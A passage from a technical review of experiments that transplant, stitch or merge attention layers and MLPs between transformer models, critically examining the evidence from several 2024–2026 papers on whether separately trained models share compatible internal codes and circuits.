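| Random | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 59.1 ± 7.0 | 76.4 ± 23.2 | 82.7 ± 11.6 |
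| Duplicate removal, whole model | 18.9 ± 26.6 | 53.4 ± 0.1 | 44.6 ± 5.1 | 93.5 ± 1.6 |
| Duplicate removal, attention only | 88.9 ± 27.1 | 81.1 ± 12.2 | 54.4 ± 10.4 | 98.1 ± 2.8 |
| Automaton, whole model | 10.5 ± 0.5 | 69.6 ± 7.9 | 91.0 ± 16.1 | 76.9 ± 1.4 |
| Automaton, MLPs only | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 63.1 ± 14.4 | 70.5 ± 31.6 | 77.1 ± 8.1 |
| Attention from duplicate removal, MLPs from automaton | 94.4 ± 2.5 | 80.3 ± 13.9 | 82.9 ± 16.9 | 99.4 ± 0.2 |
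| Nested brackets (16 kinds), whole model | 96.9 ± 1.0 | 87.8 ± 4.2 | 83.5 ± 0.6 | 95.5 ± 1.0 |

The combined network averages 89.3% over the four tasks, while each of the four transfers from its two source models does badly on at least one task. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the useful structures can be combined modularly.

However, the last row comes from a different table in their paper. The bracket model, transferred whole, averages 90.9% and beats the combined network on every task except sorting, though only barely on reversed addition. A starting point can therefore work well on all four tasks without recombination.

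The duplicate-removal attention layers do about as well on addition without the automaton's MLPs as with them, and the whole automaton model does better on reversed addition than the combined network. On recall, the combined network's advantage over the attention layers alone may come from a single run, since the attention layers' standard deviation of 27.1 is what we would expect if nine runs reached about 98% and one stayed near 10%.

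The clearest sign that the automaton's MLPs help is in reversed addition, where adding them to the duplicate-removal attention layers raises accuracy from 54.4% to 82.9%. But the MLPs alone give 70.5%, slightly less than a random start. They may mainly be offsetting harm from the attention layers, and it is unclear whether this depends on anything learned from the automaton. Shuffling the MLPs before combining them would help answer this, especially since shuffled weights did fairly well on reversed addition in the earlier test. Another control would pair the attention layers with MLPs from a different procedure.

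Even if the MLPs prove essential, the experiment doesn't show that the combined network can perform two learned functions, because none of the four tasks requires it to remove duplicates or run the automaton. Fine-tuning also produced a different model for each task, so no single network achieved all four scores.

Jiang and colleagues repeated this recombination in the longer paper but didn't report it for any other pair of models. They also combined procedures by training one model on data from two of them, with a token marking which procedure applies. Some mixtures of duplicate removal and list merging prepared models for English text or Java code better than either procedure alone. These tests don't include the four tasks above, so they don't show whether mixing data works better than mixing weights.

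### Each model has its own code

Swapping parts between separately trained models would probably fail without further training, even if the models did the same task. Suppose two models add 1 modulo 4, and both store the digits 0 to 3 a quarter turn apart on a circle. One model places the digits in anticlockwise order, so its MLP adds 1 by rotating a quarter turn anticlockwise. The other places them in clockwise order, so its MLP rotates clockwise. Each model always gives the right answer on its own, but if we put the clockwise model's MLP into the anticlockwise model, the combined model subtracts 1 from every digit.

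This freedom exists for the whole residual stream. In a model without layer normalization, choose any invertible matrix $Q$ and replace

$$W_{\text{read}} \to Q^{-1}W_{\text{read}}, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to W_{\text{write}}\,Q .$$

Here $W_{\text{read}}$ is any matrix that reads from the stream, such as $W_K$ or $W_{\text{in}}$, and $W_{\text{write}}$ is any matrix that writes to it, including the embeddings. Every vector $x$ in the stream becomes $xQ$, but the model's outputs stay the same. The training loss is therefore the same for every $Q$, so it doesn't push two runs towards the same one. Layer normalization rules out many choices of $Q$, but infinitely many remain in all but the narrowest models.

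Parts that only move tokens might survive a transplant better than parts that change them. After the change of code, an OV matrix becomes $Q^{-1}W_{OV}Q$. If $W_{OV}$ just multiplies every vector by a constant, which is one way to copy, it stays the same. A matrix that turns each digit into the next one usually changes, as in the example with the circles.

This could help explain why attention layers are useful with new random embeddings. Matching a token with an earlier copy of itself can also work with many different embeddings, because a vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with other vectors of similar length. A head that attends to the previous position would still have to adapt to new position vectors. This is only a possible explanation, since neither paper reports whether the transferred matrices have this form.

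### Different circuits for the same task

Even a shared code would not be enough if the models use different algorithms. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) studies a task that extends induction to several steps. In the input C D B C A B A, the model starts with the final A and finds that B follows A, C follows B and D follows C. The real inputs contain four such chains mixed together. Training also rewarded the model for giving the intermediate tokens, because models trained to give only the last one didn't learn the task.

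A transformer can follow the chain in several ways. The final A can collect B, C and D one at a time, or the B in A B can first collect C from the earlier pair, so that the final A later receives B and C together.

Muşat trained three 12-layer models, each with one head per layer, using the same recipe. All three solved the three-step task with very small error. He worked out their circuits from attention maps and checked them with ablations. In every model, only four heads mattered, and the first of these connected the two tokens in each pair, like the previous-token head in an induction circuit. After this first head, the circuits were very different.

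An attention layer moved from one of these models to the same place in another might therefore end up where the second model needs a different step, or where the second model's own head does nothing useful. Smaller models may differ less, since twelve layers leave a lot of room for variation when four heads are enough, but they can still differ. Huang and colleagues extracted four different programs from nine reversing models whose training differed only in the random seed.

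### Testing for a shared algorithm

It would help to know whether two models use the same algorithm before trying to exchange their parts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require describing the algorithm. It compares the models' internal vectors and counts them as similar if a linear map can turn one model's vectors into the other's and back.

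Similarity has no natural threshold, so the test also needs a reference. Sun and Toneva make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether a model is more similar to its own variant or to the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is

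$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right| ,$$

where $s$ counts how often the variant is closer, and each of the $n$ rounds makes one comparison from each model's side. If the variant always wins, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. If it wins half the time, the score is 1.

They first tried this on models with known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 transformers for each solution. Pairs of models with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting solution averaged 0.01.

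They also compared GPT-2 with Pythia, another family of language models, on the sentences about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

A high score would make two models better candidates for an exchange, but Sun and Toneva don't exchange any parts. The test can also miss a shared algorithm when the codes differ too much. In the hand-built circuits, a matrix can translate one-hot digits into the circular code but not the reverse, so two models with these codes would look less alike even if they followed the same steps. Making variants of a trained language model also requires already knowing which components its circuit contains.

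### Stitching models with a linear map

If two models have compatible codes, one can try to learn the translation between them. This is called model stitching. We run the first $l$ layers of one model, multiply the result by a matrix $S$, and pass it to the later layers of another:

$$\hat y = g_{>l}\big(f_{\le l}(x)\,S\big).$$

Training changes only $S$ and leaves the layers $f$ and $g$ frozen. Al-Zuraiqi (2026), in *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)*, traces the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi, who found in 2015 that simple linear maps could translate between separately trained image networks. By his account, Bansal and colleagues later used a single linear layer to stitch together networks trained by very different methods, and lost only 2% to 5% in accuracy. Stitching worked best at the middle layers.

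Combining one model's attention layers with another's MLPs requires translating between the models twice at every layer, whereas stitching requires only one translation in total. We must translate each MLP's input from the first model's code into the second's, then translate its output back. If an invertible matrix $S$ maps the first model's code to the second's, we can build both translations into the MLP by replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with $S\,W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $W_{\text{out}}S^{-1}$. The map may differ from layer to layer, and small errors in one layer affect the input to the next.

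A successful stitch doesn't prove that the parts already fit, because $S$ can compute part of the answer itself. On the digit task, one could train one model to reverse digits and another to add 1, then learn a map between them. But a matrix can add 1 by itself, so the stitched model might succeed even if the second model contributed nothing. A fairer test would be to learn $S$ from examples that require only copying, then freeze it and try the full task. Replacing the second model's layers with random ones would be another check.

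Al-Zuraiqi applies the idea to larger language models. He takes three middle layers of a pretrained model and trains them on text from a particular domain. He then inserts them into another model, either through a learned map or by direct replacement, followed by a short period of fine-tuning. He reports much better predictions than with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights.

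This is some evidence that groups of layers can be reused, but the inserted layers depend on the model that receives them. He trains them with a frozen copy of that model's embedding so that they learn a compatible code. Fine-tuning afterwards can repair the remaining mismatches, as in Shinnick and colleagues' experiment.

### Aligning heads before merging them

Merging is meant to produce one model with the abilities of several, usually by averaging their weights. Averaging can damage even two heads that do the same thing. Suppose one head has query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and another has $-W_Q$ and $-W_K$. Their attention scores are identical because the minus signs cancel. But the query matrices average to zero, and so do the key matrices, so the merged head attends to every position equally.

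Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, avoid this problem by merging the QK and OV circuits, $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, instead of the separate matrices. They choose each merged component $\theta$ partly by minimizing

$$\sum_t\, \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \big\|A(\hat z_x;\theta)-A(z_x;\theta_t)\big\|^2 .$$

For each model $t$ and each of its example inputs $x$, the first term compares the merged component's output with that of the original component $\theta_t$. The original receives its normal input $z_x$, but the merged component receives $\hat z_x$, which comes from the layers already merged. Later components can therefore correct some of the errors from earlier ones. A second term keeps the merged weights $\theta$ close to the original weights, especially in directions that the example inputs use.

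The merged QK matrix may have a higher rank than one head of the original size can represent. In that case, Maurya and colleagues can either approximate the matrix with a head of that size or make the head larger.

Merging a copying head with a reversing head produces a mixture of letters, as in the hand-built case, unless the input to the merged head contains information about the task. Using a larger head or aligning the original heads carefully doesn't change this, because copying and reversing require incompatible behavior from the same head.

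Maurya and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier merging methods on image, text and large language models. But they merge models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so the models start with the same code and probably keep much of it. Their method removes the ambiguity inside each head but doesn't search for the matrix $Q$ that relates the codes of two models trained from different random starts.

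### Transplants without further training

Related models may also be similar enough to exchange parts directly. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied weight matrices between the small language models Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 without further training. Phi-3.5 is an update of Phi-3 with largely the same architecture, so each matrix has a counterpart of the same shape.

To choose what to copy, they ran both models on the same inputs and measured the average size of each matrix's output. They then took the matrices with the largest differences from the model that scored higher and put them in the other one. They tried copying 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 matrices and tested the result on 50 mathematics questions. The best results for each limit on the length of the answer were:

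| Maximum answer length in tokens | Receiving model before | Source model | After transplant | Matrices copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16 |
| 64 | 16% | 20% | 20% | 16 |
| 128 | 16% | 30% | 26% | 64 |
| 256 | 34% | 34% | 36% | 8 |
| 512 | 36% | 40% | 40% | 8 |

Unlike Shinnick and colleagues' network, these models worked as soon as they were assembled. That suggests the two Phi models have very similar codes, at least where the transplants took place.

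The evidence that a transplant transfers mathematical ability is much weaker. Each question counts for two percentage points, so the improvement at 512 tokens is two more correct answers. The improvement at 32 tokens is three more, although Yoon and colleagues describe it as doubling the receiving model's score. They also chose the best of five transplant sizes using the same questions, which tends to favor lucky results.

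The largest gain, five questions with a 128-token limit, could partly reflect shorter answers. The model is prompted to solve each problem step by step, and it gets no credit if it reaches the limit before giving its final answer. A transplant that shortened the model's answers could therefore raise its score without improving its mathematics.

Yoon and colleagues also swapped parts between Gemma-2-2B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. In the best case, the weaker model then performed as well as the stronger one. As with the Phi models, the two already had closely related weights, so this result is weak evidence that a part would work in a model trained from a different random start.
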